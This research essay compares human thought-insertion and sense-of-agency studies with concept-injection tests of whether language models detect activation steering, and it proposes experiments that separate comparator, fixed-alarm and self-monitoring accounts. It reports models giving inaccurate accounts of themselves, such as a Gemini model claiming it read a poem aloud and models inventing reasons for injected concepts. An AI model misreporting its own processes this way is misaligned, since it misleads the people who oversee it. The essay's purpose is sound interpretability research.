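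These reports are ambiguous. The patient may feel that someone else is thinking in their head, or only that a finished thought came from elsewhere. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson prefer the second reading, because people often describe the same experience both as a voice and as an alien thought. One respondent to their online questionnaire wrote of voices that "are like thoughts, only they are not my own", and several others compared the experience to telepathy. On this reading, thought insertion is more like concept injection, which also adds content and leaves the model to do its own thinking.

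Psychiatrists also distinguish inserted thoughts from influenced ones. As Humpston and Broome explain in *Delusional Beliefs and Thought Insertion*, a patient with influenced thoughts feels that someone made them think something but still regards the thought as their own. A patient with inserted thoughts denies that the thought is theirs. A theory that explains only a missing sense of agency therefore seems to fit influenced thoughts better than inserted ones.

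### Frith's theory and its revision

In his 1992 book *The Cognitive Neuropsychology of Schizophrenia*, Frith traced passivity experiences to a failure to monitor one's own intentions. He proposed that when people decide to do something, a monitor in the brain receives a copy of the intention, which lets them recognise the resulting action as their own. If the copy does not arrive, the action still happens, but the person has no record of having intended it. Frith extended this account to thinking. People ordinarily feel some effort and choice as they move from one thought to the next, and thoughts that came without that feeling might well seem alien.

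Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert (2000), in *Explaining the symptoms of schizophrenia*, moved the fault from the intention to the prediction. They proposed that patients lack awareness of certain aspects of motor control because the brain fails to derive the predicted consequences of an action from its forward model. Blakemore and colleagues later set out the revised explanation in more detail:

1. The patient has a goal, intends to move, and is aware of both.
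2. The brain sends a suitable motor command, and the movement succeeds.
3. The forward model's prediction of the movement is faulty, or the patient is not aware of it.
4. People become aware of starting a movement before they could have any feedback from it, so this awareness must depend on the prediction. Without the prediction, the patient does not feel that they started the movement.
5. The brain also cannot use the prediction to attenuate the sensations that the movement causes, so it classifies them as coming from outside.
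6. The patient's system of beliefs is faulty too, and the patient interprets the odd experience in an irrational way.

*A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* distinguishes two feelings that depend on the prediction. The feeling of initiation comes from merely having a prediction, while the feeling of self-production comes from a match between the prediction and the sensation. Only the feeling of self-production needs a comparator.

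The revision fits the clinical reports better than the 1992 version did. Patients with delusions of control generally know what they meant to do, which would be hard to explain if their intentions went unmonitored. The revision also explains how these patients differ from people with an anarchic hand, whose movements really do conflict with their intentions.

But the revision has a problem that the older theory did not. Forward models also guide movement, so someone whose forward model failed should be clumsy, and people with delusions of control mostly aren't. Frith acknowledged this in a retrospective on the theory some twenty years after his book. He wrote that the automatic predictions that guide movement appear to be intact in these patients, and that the trouble lies in how they experience their actions. This seems right, but it means that an intact comparator in the motor system does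 not guarantee a normal sense of agency.

The sixth step is more important than its place at the end suggests. A missing prediction could make a movement feel unstarted or external, but it contains no information that would identify the cause as a computer, a neighbour or a man called Chris. In *The neural basis of hallucinations and delusions*, Frith (2005) accepted that abnormal prediction is not enough to explain why patients feel that another agent is in control.

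### What experiments with patients found

If patients with passivity experiences cannot predict the effects of their movements, they should be able to tickle themselves. In 2000, Blakemore and her co-workers asked psychiatric patients to rate a touch on the left palm, produced either by their own right hand or by the experimenter. Fifteen of the patients had passivity experiences, heard voices or both, and 23 had neither symptom. Blakemore and colleagues report in their review that healthy people and the patients without these symptoms felt their own touch as weaker than the experimenter's, while the patients with the symptoms did not feel this difference.

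The revised theory predicts this, but the group with symptoms was small and included both people who heard voices and people who felt controlled. The experiment also measured how the touch felt and did not ask patients who they thought had caused it. The review also reports a result that concerns movement more directly. Patients with delusions of control had no difficulty correcting a movement when they could see their hand, but they failed to make the very fast corrections that depend on predicting where the hand will be.

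Researchers at the Institut des Sciences Cognitives in Lyon tested attribution directly in 2001. Participants moved a joystick with their right hand, which a mirror hid from view. Instead they saw a computer-drawn hand holding a joystick. The drawn hand copied their movement exactly, deviated from it by 5 to 40 degrees, or followed it 50 to 500 milliseconds late. After each movement, participants said whether the movement they saw exactly matched the one they had made. Each person judged 84 rotated movements, 84 delayed ones and 12 undistorted ones. All groups were nearly always right about the undistorted movements. The table gives the median share of distorted movements that each group accepted as its own.

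| Group | Rotated movements accepted | Delayed movements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 6 patients with delusions of control | 67% | 64% |
| 18 patients without such delusions | 46% | 59% |
| 29 healthy people | 39% | 35% |

Both groups of patients tolerated long delays, so this tolerance seems to be associated with schizophrenia in general. The groups differed in how much rotation they tolerated. Patients without delusions of control accepted about half of the movements when the rotation was between 15 and 20 degrees, much like healthy people, while patients with these delusions still accepted half at 30 to 40 degrees.

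The researchers asked for confirmation of their result because the critical group had only six patients. They also left out five patients who accepted more than 90% of movements even at rotations of 25 degrees and above. None of these five had delusions of control, so extreme tolerance can occur without the symptom, and including them would have narrowed the gap between the two patient groups. However, an earlier experiment by Daprati and colleagues is consistent with the main result. When people saw an experimenter's hand make the same gesture as their own, healthy people mistook it for their own on about 30% of trials, patients without delusions of control on 57%, and patients with them on 80%.

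Oddly, patients who disown their own movements in daily life accept too many foreign movements as their own in the laboratory. The Lyon researchers suggested that someone who takes other people's movements for their own might come to feel under other people's influence. That is possible, but it doesn't describe the patient with the pen, who disowned a movement that was his own.

A loss of precision better explains the laboratory results, because a precision-weighted comparator tolerates larger errors when σ, their usual spread, is larger. If healthy people reject half of the movements at about 17.5 degrees and patients with delusions of control at about 35, and both groups apply the same threshold as a multiple of σ, σ is twice as large in the patients. Synofzik and colleagues found more direct evidence in 2010. Patients with schizophrenia pointed in a virtual-reality set-up that rotated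 what they saw of the movement, and they needed larger rotations than healthy people to notice. Their estimates of where they had pointed also varied more when they had no visual feedback. Both the rotation they needed and the variability of their estimates increased with the severity of their delusions of control. When they could see the rotated movement, their estimates shifted further towards it than those of healthy people.

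*The experience of agency* concludes that people weigh several cues to decide whether they caused something, and that patients with an imprecise internal prediction rely more on the other cues. In the joystick experiment, those cues suggested that the movement was the participant's own, because a hand appeared where the participant's hand was and moved when it moved. In daily life, a mood, a suspicion or a remark from someone nearby might suggest the opposite. This would explain why patients sometimes claim movements they didn't make and sometimes disown movements they did. It also means that a less precise comparator cannot by itself explain why a patient disowns a movement, since it would miss more mismatches.

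### Whether thoughts come with a command to copy

The evidence so far is about movement. It is much more doubtful that the comparator can also explain thought insertion, the symptom most relevant to injected concepts.

The philosopher John Campbell was an early supporter of Frith's model. He treated thinking as a motor process in which a person's beliefs and desires produce an instruction to think something, the brain keeps a copy of the instruction, and the thought feels like the person's own if it matches the copy. Gallagher reports in *Neurocognitive models of schizophrenia* (2004) that Campbell considered the model the most economical explanation of how people can be wrong about whose thought they are having. Gallagher was unconvinced and asked why anyone would need a mechanism to monitor thoughts they are already conscious of.

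In *The comparator account on thought insertion, alien voices and inner speech* (2014), Agustín Vicente raises the main difficulty, which is specifying what the brain compares to what. When someone reaches for a cup, the brain copies the command to the muscles and predicts what the arm will feel and the eyes will see. When someone judges that it is about to rain, no muscle receives a command and no sensation follows. Vicente also reviews two objections by Vosgerau and Newen. The first is that the comparator starts from an intention, but an intention is itself a thought, so it would need an earlier intention, and so on without end. The second is that the brain can correct a reach while it is under way, whereas people do not seem able to steer a thought towards its target as it forms.

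It is also unclear what purpose a comparator for thoughts would serve. People need to distinguish their own movements from events in the world, but thoughts have no obvious outside source. Vicente acknowledges the reply that not every trait has to be useful. The mechanism might also have developed for some other task, as Lindsey supposes the detector in language models did.

The most damaging objection is that ordinary thoughts also arrive unbidden, as when a forgotten name comes back or a tune starts playing in someone's head. These thoughts are neither intended nor predicted, so a comparator for thoughts should register a large error, yet they don't feel as if someone else produced them. *Delusions of Thought Insertion and the Sense of Agency* points out that this undermines the usual account of delusions, in which a patient adopts a bizarre belief to explain a bizarre experience. If unbidden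 thoughts are common, the feeling of not having produced a thought is not strange enough to call for the explanation that someone else produced it.

Langland-Hassan (2015), in *Hearing a Voice as one's own*, defends a version of self-monitoring for thoughts that take the form of inner speech, or silent talk to oneself. Speaking aloud involves motor commands, and he argues that inner speech does too. These commands need not come from an intention. Someone who ducks to avoid a frisbee sends commands to their muscles without deciding to, and people with Tourette's syndrome may shout words they would much rather not say. Inserted thoughts could be silent outbursts of this kind. The regress then stops, because a motor command is not a thought and needs no earlier intention.

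The theory also suggests why a tune in the head feels like one's own. Even an unintended tune would come from a motor command, so the brain would dampen it like any other self-produced sensation. An inserted thought would also come from a motor command, but the dampening would have failed. However, patients disown only some of their thoughts, often ones with similar content, and a general fault in the dampening would presumably affect all of them. The theory would have to explain why the dampening fails for a thought like "Kill God" but still works for everyday thoughts, such as what to buy at the shop.

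Patients' descriptions of their voices also do not fit easily with the idea that voices and inserted thoughts seem alien because inner speech is not dampened. If undampened inner speech becomes a voice, one might expect the voice to be louder or clearer than ordinary verbal thought. In a survey that Langland-Hassan cites, 70% of people who heard voices said the voices were not usually louder than their own verbal thoughts, and 80% said they were not usually clearer. He treats such figures as evidence that hallucinated voices and inserted thoughts are much the same phenomenon, and he may well be right.

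Vicente argues that this poses a dilemma for the comparator account. If the brain normally dampens inner speech, a comparator failure should make patients hear voices, so inserted thoughts must really be heard voices. If inner speech is faint because it is only simulated speech, a failure could leave it sounding normal while the patient still attributes it to someone else. But then the comparator no longer explains why other patients hear voices.

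Langland-Hassan's position is only partly a defence of the comparator. He argues that the brain could filter out the effects of its own commands without predicting them or comparing anything. He also sketches an alternative in which the problem is the meaning of inner speech rather than its loudness, similar to Wernicke's aphasia, in which people speak fluently but often make no sense. More recently, in *Thought Insertion as a Persecutory Delusion*, he has proposed that thought insertion is a form of persecutory delusion, the conviction that others mean to do one harm, and has contrasted this with theories that begin with an anomalous experience.

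Frith himself came to doubt that his theory extended to thoughts. Vicente reports that in 2012 Frith held that the theory could not account for thought insertion, and that he seemed for the first time to wonder whether thinking is an action.

Some of these objections do not apply to language models. The comparator Lindsey suggests would predict a model's activity from the preceding text, so it would not need a command to copy, and it is clear which two things it would compare. The objection from unbidden thoughts does apply, because a state can be unexpected in its context and still be the system's own.

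### From "something is off" to "someone did it"

In 2008, Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen proposed a two-step theory of agency that gives the comparator a smaller role. The first step is a feeling of agency. The brain combines cues from movement and the senses, and if they don't fit together, the person feels that something about the action is odd, but not who is responsible. A judgment of agency may follow, in which the person uses what they know and believe about the situation to decide who or what caused the action.

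Some clinical descriptions fit this order. Humpston and Broome write that patients usually begin disoriented, asking themselves whether a thought is theirs, rather than firmly convinced that it belongs to somebody else. They may later settle on an answer that ends the uncertainty. *The experience of agency* distinguishes patients who have only a vague, strange experience of not having caused an action from those who go on to blame a friend, a neighbour or the devil.

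The two steps, feeling and judgement, also help explain unbidden thoughts. A tune that starts in someone's head for no reason may feel slightly odd, but the person knows that tunes do this and judges it to be their own. A patient who is frightened, or who already suspects the neighbours, may have a similar feeling and judge that the thought came from someone else.

Healthy people can also reach such a judgment if someone suggests it to them. In 2013, the psychologists Swiney and Sousa told participants that a machine could transfer thoughts from one person's mind to another's, though it actually did nothing. Participants clicked a mouse whenever they thought of a target word and believed that the thought was not their own. Within five minutes, 72% had attributed at least one thought to the other person. Their comparators were presumably working, and no thoughts had been transferred, but they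 had been told where foreign thoughts might come from, and some of their ordinary thoughts seemed to fit that explanation.

Some philosophers dispute the two-step theory. They hold that in delusions of control, patients already experience another agent at work and simply believe that experience, rather than explaining a neutral feeling afterward. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson suggest that some people's inserted thoughts seem alien because they anticipate them anxiously as the thoughts take shape. This is nearly the opposite of a comparator theory, on which anticipating a thought should make it feel more like one's own. They call their proposal tentative, but it shows that one can explain the alien quality without a failed prediction.

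A theory with so many cues can also fit almost any result after the fact, as Carruthers complained. It is most useful here for separating the feeling that something is off from the judgment that something else caused the movement or thought. A person can have the feeling without reaching the judgment, or reach the judgment with little or no feeling to support it.

### When an electrode sets off the activity

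In all these cases the researcher has to guess what happened inside the patient's head. Electrical stimulation of the brain, the nearest human equivalent to concept injection, removes some of the guesswork because a surgeon chooses where and when to apply the current. Surgeons do this mainly to find out which areas they must not damage. The patients are awake, so the surgeons can ask them what they notice.

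Wilder Penfield, who operated on people with epilepsy in Montreal, often made a patient's hand move by applying an electrode to the motor cortex. He wrote in 1975 that when he asked patients about the movement, they always answered, "I didn't do that. You did." When he made them produce a sound, they told him that he had pulled it out of them. A comparator explains well why the movement surprised them. The current starts the movement without the preparation that normally precedes it, so there is no prediction to match it. But the patients also named Penfield as the cause, which they could do because they knew that a surgeon was stimulating their brain. Without that knowledge, they might have explained the same feeling differently.

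In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), José Delgado described a patient who, by contrast, regarded the movements that brain stimulation produced as his own. Stimulating the man's internal capsule, deep in the brain, made him turn his head and move slowly from side to side as if he were looking for something. Delgado repeated the stimulation six times over two days with similar results. The patient always gave a reason for moving, saying he was looking for his slippers, had heard a noise, or felt restless.

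Delgado could not tell whether the current had caused a movement that the patient then made up reasons for, as people with utilisation behaviour seem to do, or an impression, such as a noise, that gave him an actual reason to look around. In the second case, the patient's explanation would have been correct but incomplete, because it left out the current. Either way, the patient did not detect that the activity came from outside.

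The difference may depend partly on how much of the normal process the current sets off. A twitch from the motor cortex has no plan behind it, but a smooth search of the room may come with the predictions and impulses that accompany ordinary action, and a comparator that received all of these would detect no error. If so, a comparator would detect crude interference more easily than interference that begins early enough to produce its own predictions.

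In 2009, Desmurget and colleagues separated intention from movement by stimulating different areas of the cortex in seven patients during surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, gave patients a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot when it was done on the right side, and to move their lips or talk when it was done on the left. When the researchers increased the current, the patients believed they had done so, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients move their mouths and limbs, but these patients firmly denied having moved.

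The researchers concluded that intention and the awareness of moving arise from parietal activity before a movement, which agrees with the view of Blakemore and colleagues that people mostly experience the predicted state of their body. Both results are awkward for the comparator account, though, because a strong error signal should occur when a patient believes they have moved a limb that stayed still, and when a limb moves without the patient being aware of a plan. Patients reported nothing foreign in either case. The error may not have occurred, or it may have occurred without reaching the patient's awareness, and the experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities. The patients with evoked desires also described them as their own, even though a current had produced them.

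Langland-Hassan discusses work from 1963 in which Penfield and Phanor Perot made patients hear voices by electrically stimulating the temporal lobe, which processes sound and language. Wu and Cho take this as evidence that spontaneous activity in hearing areas is enough to produce a hallucinated voice, without any failure of self-monitoring. Langland-Hassan replies that the current may have spread through existing connections to the areas that produce speech, or may have turned inner speech already under way into a voice. Researchers can therefore know where they put the electrode without knowing which activity the patient is reporting. The same caution applies to a vector injected into a model, because it passes through dozens of further layers before the model answers.

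All these observations come from small numbers of patients, in operating theatres or with implanted electrodes, and several rely on a surgeon's recollection of what patients said. They can show that a combination is possible, such as a person taking an evoked movement as their own, but not how common it is.

### Consequences for testing a language model

A mismatch can occur without feeling alien, as when a tune comes to mind or a hand corrects its course unnoticed. If a test contains only injection trials and trials on which nothing unusual happens, a model could score perfectly by reporting any unusual activity as an injection. The test also needs trials on which the model's activity is unusual without an injection, for example because the prompt abruptly changes subject. A model that reports an injection on those trials too has given no evidence that it can recognise interference.

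Foreign activity can also pass as one's own, so a model's denial does not show that the injection had no effect. When the vector for "vegetables" led a Claude model to remark on how healthy vegetables are, the reply was closer to the explanation Delgado's patient gave about his slippers than to a failure to notice. Recording only yes or no groups such replies with trials in which the vector did nothing. A better experiment would separately record whether the concept influenced the reply, and ask the model why it brought the concept up. An invented reason would suggest that the model treats the concept as its own choice.

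Judging the source of an anomaly is a further step after detecting it, and the experimenter can easily supply that judgment. Lindsey's prompt explains that researchers may inject thoughts, much as Penfield's patients could tell from the operating theatre that the surgeon might be causing their movements. After such a prompt, a model that detects only that something is off can report an injected thought. A test of self-monitoring should therefore ask separately whether anything is unusual and what caused it, and should vary the causes suggested in the prompt independently of the real one. If the model's answer changes with the suggestion while the real cause stays the same, the judgment came from the prompt.

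## Turn the two accounts into predictions that differ

On standard trials, the comparator and self-monitoring accounts both predict that the model will answer yes when someone has injected "dust" and no when nobody has injected anything. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter needs trials on which their predictions differ, and finding such trials requires stating each account more exactly. A transformer could compare several different things, and a mechanism simpler than a comparator could also produce the reports.

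### What the comparator account commits to

Write m(c) for the activation that the comparator predicts from the context, c, at some layer and position, and h' for the actual activation. The prediction error is then e = h' − m(c). As in the example of the worn-out mouse, the comparator divides the error by its usual spread. With many axes, it does this for each one and adds up the squares:

d² = e₁²/σ₁² + e₂²/σ₂² + …

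Statisticians call d the Mahalanobis distance. This short formula for it holds if the errors along different axes are independent. The model reports an injection when d² exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a network has only two axes, and the error has a variance of 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second. An injection of length 2 gives a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1 along the first axis and 2²/0.25 = 16 along the second. With a threshold of 6, the comparator misses the first injection and catches the second. If the errors are normally distributed, undisturbed activity would exceed this threshold on about 5% of trials. With that noise added to the injections, the comparator detects the first on about 13% of trials and the second on about 96%.

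Two concepts can therefore have equally long vectors and very different detection rates. The evidence so far suggests that length is not what matters most. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* tested whether models could tell which of ten positions in a prompt contained an injected concept. Accuracy fell below chance when the injected vectors had the same length but random directions. The paper also compared concepts the models located well with concepts they located badly. In the attention heads that influence whether a model reports anything, the change in the signal was only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger for the well-located concepts, but the heads' match with that change was 1.20 to 1.80 times stronger.

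The comparator account also says that the report expresses the error "and nothing more", which can be written as a condition on probabilities:

P(yes | e, cause) = P(yes | e)

A given error leads to the same answer whether it came from an injection, a strange prompt or the network's own noise.

Testing this condition requires comparing errors of similar size. If a model reports 40% of injections and 10% of odd prompts, it may be recognising injections, or the injections may have caused larger errors. The experimenter also has to choose the odd prompts carefully. An instruction to keep thinking about dust makes activity for "dust" expected, so it should cause little error in a comparator that uses the context well, while an abrupt change of subject should cause more.

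### What the network could be comparing

The formula above compares a *state* with its context. A transformer can do this because an injection that starts partway through the prompt leaves the earlier positions untouched. Attention heads above the injection layer can fetch information from those clean positions, and an MLP can compare it with the disturbed activation at the current position. If the experimenter injected the concept from the first token onwards, those layers would have no clean positions to use, and this kind of comparator should do worse.

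The network could also compare a word that appears in its turn with the word it had been about to write, which is the closest parallel to an efference copy. Lindsey studied this by prefilling the model's turn with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asking whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. A model could reach that answer by rereading the conversation and working out what it would have said, or by using what it had computed before the word appeared. To find out which, Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the positions before the prefill. The model then accepted the word as intended more often, but not when he injected the vector after the prefill. This suggests that it used the earlier activations. Lindsey proposes that certain attention heads make the comparison, with the query representing the word in the text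 and the key representing the intended word.

This comparison cannot explain a reply that opens by reporting an injected thought, because the model has not yet written anything it did not intend. It could explain the reply in which Opus 4.1 wrote "amphitheaters" and then changed its answer. The two abilities also seem to depend on different parts of the network. Lindsey's injections affected the prefill answers most at a layer slightly over halfway up Opus 4.1, below the best layer for reports of injected thoughts. An odd word in the model's turn is not enough to trigger such a report. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok." in the prompt with a concept word, such as "Bread.", and injected nothing, they found no false positives.

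Finally, the network could compare the *text* it reads with the text its altered state predicts. Under the vector for "dust", the model predicts text about dust, so an ordinary question about injected thoughts does not match this prediction. Here the text is normal and the injection has distorted the prediction. Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, call this "probability matching" and report that Lederman and Mahowald found evidence that it explains some but not all of the models' behaviour.

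An experimenter could separate surprise at the text from a comparison of states by starting the injection at the last token before the reply. Almost no text would be left to cause surprise, but the model's state would still differ from what would be expected from the context. If the model kept reporting injections at the same rate, surprise at the text could not be producing the reports.

### A fixed alarm that predicts nothing

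A simpler device could produce the same reports without any prediction. It has a set of directions in activation space, w₁, w₂ and so on, each with its own limit, and it fires when

wᵢ · h' > bᵢ for at least one i

The dot product measures the activity along a direction. The limits bᵢ are constants, whereas a comparator's estimate of normal activity, m(c), changes with the context. If the alarm has a low limit along one axis and a high limit along the other, it can miss one injection of length 2 and catch another, as the comparator did. So uneven detection rates are not evidence of a prediction.

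This is essentially the single-layer detector that Lindsey considered too simple because the normal level of activity depends on the prompt. That is a good objection to a detector that has to work in any conversation. But the control trials in an injection experiment usually all use the same prompt, so constant limits could be enough to avoid false positives. Macar and colleagues found no false positives with three different wordings of the prompt, but all three prompts included an explanation that researchers might inject thoughts, and none made a concept such as "dust" likely.

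Their study of Gemma-3-27B also found parts that resemble such alarms. Just above the injection layer, many features (directions that an interpretability tool had picked out in the MLP layers) became steadily more active as the injection grew stronger. Some were specific to a topic, such as one for geological terms that responded to "granite". This pattern fits a large bank of alarms, each covering one direction, better than a single alarm. Macar and colleagues also took 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two vectors in each pair, in both directions. Both directions triggered reports in 23.3% of pairs. A bank with alarms for both directions could produce this result, but a single alarm could not, because it cannot fire for both a vector and its opposite.

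The comparator and the alarm differ in how they respond when the context changes. Suppose activity along the "dust" direction is normally 0 in a conversation about tax law and 2 in one about cleaning, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. The comparator fires when d² exceeds 6, and the alarm fires when activity exceeds 1.5.

| Conversation | Injection | Activity | Comparator | Fixed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
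| Tax law | none | 0 | silent (d² = 0) | silent |
| Tax law | +2 | 2 | fires (d² = 16) | fires |
| Cleaning | none | 2 | silent (d² = 0) | fires |
| Cleaning | +2 | 4 | fires (d² = 16) | fires |
| Cleaning | −2 | 0 | fires (d² = 16) | silent |

Most experiments use only the two tax-law rows, where both devices are always right. The last row is especially useful because subtracting "dust" from a conversation about cleaning lowers the activity to a level that is ordinary in other conversations, so only a system that expected dust could detect that it was missing.

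### What self-monitoring requires beyond an error

Neither the comparator nor the alarm needs to represent a state as the model's own. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) makes this point about anomaly detectors in general. What else the model would need to introspect depends partly on the definition of introspection, and researchers have proposed several for language models.

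Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give the least demanding definition of introspection. They count a model's report about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. In one of their two examples, a Google Gemini model was asked to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six steps and said it had read the poem aloud several times. It had no way to read aloud, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating how people describe their writing.

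The other conversation was about the model's sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each next token. A model cannot read this setting directly. When Comșa and Shanahan set the temperature low and asked whether it was high or low, Gemini answered that it was relatively low because its recent responses had been consistent. They count this as a minimal case of introspection, since the temperature shaped the text and the text led to the answer.

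Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this counts too much as introspection. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now correctly report having a fever, and the fever caused the report, but they have only read an instrument that anyone could read. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the process behind the report must give information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less.

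They tested the temperature example on four models from OpenAI and Google. The models wrote a factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. Every model nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, even when the setting was the opposite. The models also judged their own temperature no more accurately than that of another model whose sentence they had read.

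Concept injection appears to meet this stricter definition, because a third party who sees just the prompt can only guess. Singh and colleagues agree that the method guarantees privileged access. But whether it does depends on what the third party is allowed to use. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to find the altered sentence from the activations at layer 24 of 64. It was right 99.1% of the time, about ten percentage points more often than the model. A third party who could run the lower layers and attach such a probe would do better than the model with less computation. However, the probe needed 288 labelled trials for training, which arguably count as special knowledge.

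The probe also worked, though less well, on an untrained network. It found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. A network with random weights is surely not monitoring itself, so information about an injection can spread to the position where the model will answer just because of how transformers work, before the network has learned to use it.

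Privileged access does not distinguish the two accounts, because a comparator that reads internal activations has it too. Singh and colleagues therefore also require second-order representation. They note that a language model uses its hidden states for everything it does. A model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative uses its hidden states to do so, but nobody concludes that it introspects on its representation of sentiment.

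They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds a limit, to show how little an accurate report proves. The rule could detect injections reliably, and the injection would cause the report, but the rule would not represent the state as a state. They compare this missing representation to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, for example by adding two numbers. A reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. Transformers always use their hidden states in the ordinary way, and the question is whether they also represent those states reflectively.

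Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for this, in part because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. But they describe evidence that would make it more likely:

- The signal responds to whatever it supposedly represents. If it represents "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to several kinds of abnormality and not only to steering vectors.
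- Other processes in the model use the signal as information about the model's processing, for instance to express more doubt or to correct an answer.
- One can separate what the signal represents from the cue that sets it off. If a detector of long vectors supposedly represents injections, it should stay quiet when a vector is long for another reason and respond when an injection leaves the length unchanged.

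A real monitor might represent what a state contains without representing where it came from, so self-monitoring does not predict that a model can name the source. And a detector that had learned a distinctive feature of steering vectors could name the source correctly without any second-order representation. Telling an injection from an odd prompt is therefore evidence against a bare comparator, but it does not prove self-monitoring.

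Another difficulty is that the "I" in a model's report may not refer to the model. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, a forum essay, asks why an anomaly signal should be about the model when it could be part of the model's representation of whoever is writing the text. Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, in which "I" rarely refers to the model, so a first-person report is weak evidence that the model represents the anomaly as its own. One way to check is to ask the model under injection whether *another* model has an injected thought. A model that is monitoring itself should say yes only when asked about itself.

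These points make the self-monitoring account testable by experiment. On this account, the report and other things the model does must depend on a representation of the state as the model's own and as uncalled for. Two errors of the same size can then lead to different answers if the model can identify the state behind one error, but not the other, as its own response to the prompt.

### Is the difference only verbal?

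One could object that a comparator working on internal states is already a form of self-monitoring. Its output depends on the system's own activity, and the model uses that output to say something true about itself. Lederman and Mahowald accept such a mechanism as genuine introspection, even if it registers only that something is unusual. They compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's influential 1977 account of human introspection. On Lederman and Mahowald's reading of that account, people do detect that something unusual is happening in their thinking, then make up an explanation of what it is. If that is introspection in people, it seems arbitrary to demand more of a language model.

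The line between responding to a state and representing it may not be sharp either. The forum essay gives the example of an animal trained to call out when it sees red. The animal may be responding to the apple in front of it or to the redness of its own experience. It is hard to say what would settle this, partly because the animal's behaviour is consistent with both, and perhaps partly because there is no clear distinction between them.

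Some evidence also suggests that detecting anomalies is part of a wider ability. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that model components responsible for detecting anomalies also help the model report signals that arise without intervention. If so, the comparator could be part of a more general monitor. However, the overlap was moderate, and two tasks can share a component without sharing a representation of the self. For example, both might use an attention head that carries information from one position to another.

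The objection is right about the word, but the two mechanisms would still behave differently. A developer might ask a model whether anyone has tampered with it. If the answer depends only on the size and direction of an error, a harmless but bizarre document could cause a false alarm, and an injection that suited the conversation could go unnoticed. A model that represented its own state and what had led to it could avoid at least some of these mistakes. This is why Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from a prompt that pushes them towards the same concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) goes further by trying to estimate the contrast between detecting anomalies and having access to one's own states.

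The objection is stronger when the comparator is more elaborate. If a comparator predicted the model's next state from its previous states, tracked where each error came from and passed the result to the rest of the network, it would meet most of the conditions for self-monitoring. The two accounts would then predict the same behaviour and differ only in name. The accounts to test are therefore the simple comparator and a monitor with at least some of these additions.

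### The tests and what each account predicts

The test for response bias comes first because it affects how we interpret all the others. If an injection makes the model say yes to everything, a yes to the question about injected thoughts carries no information. The next three tests measure only behaviour, and their results help decide what to look for inside the network. The last tests whether the model uses the information for anything besides reporting it.

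| Test | Fixed alarm | Comparator | Self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask other yes-or-no questions during the injection | No general rise in yes answers, but perhaps a yes about another model | Same as the alarm | No general rise, and a yes only about itself |
| Make the state unusual through the prompt instead of an injection | Reports an injection if the prompt raises activity past a limit | Reports an injection as often as for a real one that causes the same error | Can tell the two apart at least some of the time |
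| Make the concept expected before injecting it, or remove an expected one | Reports do not depend on what is expected, and a removal goes unnoticed | Reports fall as the error shrinks, and a removal triggers them | The model can still say that the concept is active when it comes as no surprise |
| Ask for the concept, strength and position | At most, which limits the activity passed | Whatever the size, direction and position of the error reveal | Details that fit together as a description of one state |
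| Look inside the network | Detectors whose limits stay the same in every context | A prediction that changes with the context, and a signal that follows the difference | Also a representation of the state that several tasks use |
| See whether the model uses the information | A report, with no further effect on its judgment | Same as the alarm | The model discounts the injected concept, expresses doubt or corrects its answer |

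## Check first that the injection does not simply make the model say yes

A large vector added to the residual stream disturbs much of what the later layers compute, including the choice between "yes" and "no". If that disturbance alone produces the reports, we need neither a comparator nor self-monitoring to explain them.

Lindsey tested whether injection simply makes the model say yes by asking unrelated questions whose answer is plainly no. Claude Opus 4.1 did not say yes to them more often under injection. This does not rule out a general bias toward yes, because an injection can push the answers to two questions equally far toward yes and flip only the one that was already closer to yes.

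### How an equal shift can look like detection

Before a model picks its next word, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. The difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" is the log-odds of yes:

L = logit(yes) − logit(no) = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

If only those two words are possible, P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

Suppose L is −5 for the question about injected thoughts and −12 for "Is the Earth flat?", and the injection adds 6 to both. L rises to +1 for the first question, which raises the share of yes answers from 0.7% to 73%. For the second, L rises to −6, and the model still answers yes only 0.25% of the time. An experimenter who ran 50 control trials with the second question would have an 88% chance of seeing no yes answers, and might conclude that the injection had no effect on factual questions.

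An injection could also make the model less confident about everything, which would move L towards zero whether it was positive or negative. The table compares a constant push of 6 with a loss of confidence that shrinks L to a tenth of its size.

| Question | Before | After a push of 6 | After shrinking to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, answer no | −12 (0.0006% yes) | −6 (0.25%) | −1.2 (23%) |
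| About an injected thought | −5 (0.7%) | +1 (73%) | −0.5 (38%) |
| No clear answer | 0 (50%) | +6 (99.8%) | 0 (50%) |
| Factual, answer yes | +12 (over 99.99%) | +18 (over 99.99%) | +1.2 (77%) |

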